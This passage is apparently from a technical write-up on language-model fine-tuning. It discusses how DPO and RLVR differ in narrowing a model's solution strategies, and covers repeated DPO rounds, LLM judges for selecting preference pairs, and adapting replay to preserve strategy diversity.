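The feedback loop should be weaker in DPO with a single batch of pairs. The pairs are fixed before training, so a strategy that gains probability doesn't appear in more of them. At the DPO optimum, two equally accurate strategies keep their relative shares, whereas RLVR can concentrate on one of them by chance. A single round of DPO can still narrow the model's strategies if some are more accurate than others.

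Repeated rounds of DPO bring back the feedback loop, because each new batch is sampled from the updated model. If strategy B has fallen to 2% of samples, a pool of four responses misses it on 92% of prompts, and those prompts can't produce preference pairs that favor it. Developers who train in rounds should run the check after each round.

The result for textual rewards should also apply to selecting pairs. If a developer picks chosen responses for their unusual wording, as one version of DivPO does, the labels reward unusual wording regardless of the strategy. The size of the effect could be quite different, because RLVR applies its reward at every step.

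An LLM judge is probably safer for selecting DPO pairs than as a reward in RLVR, because it doesn't score the model's new outputs during a round of training. But if the judge consistently misclassifies a certain style as a new strategy, the chosen responses will share that style and the model can learn it. Reusing the same judge across rounds would make this more likely.

A developer could adapt replay to repeated DPO by storing one correct solution per strategy for each prompt and using the stored solutions equally often as chosen responses in later rounds. DPO can lower the probability of a chosen response, so a closer copy of replay would add a loss term that directly raises the probability of the stored solutions. The method is untested on preference pairs and would depend on a judge to recognize each strategy.
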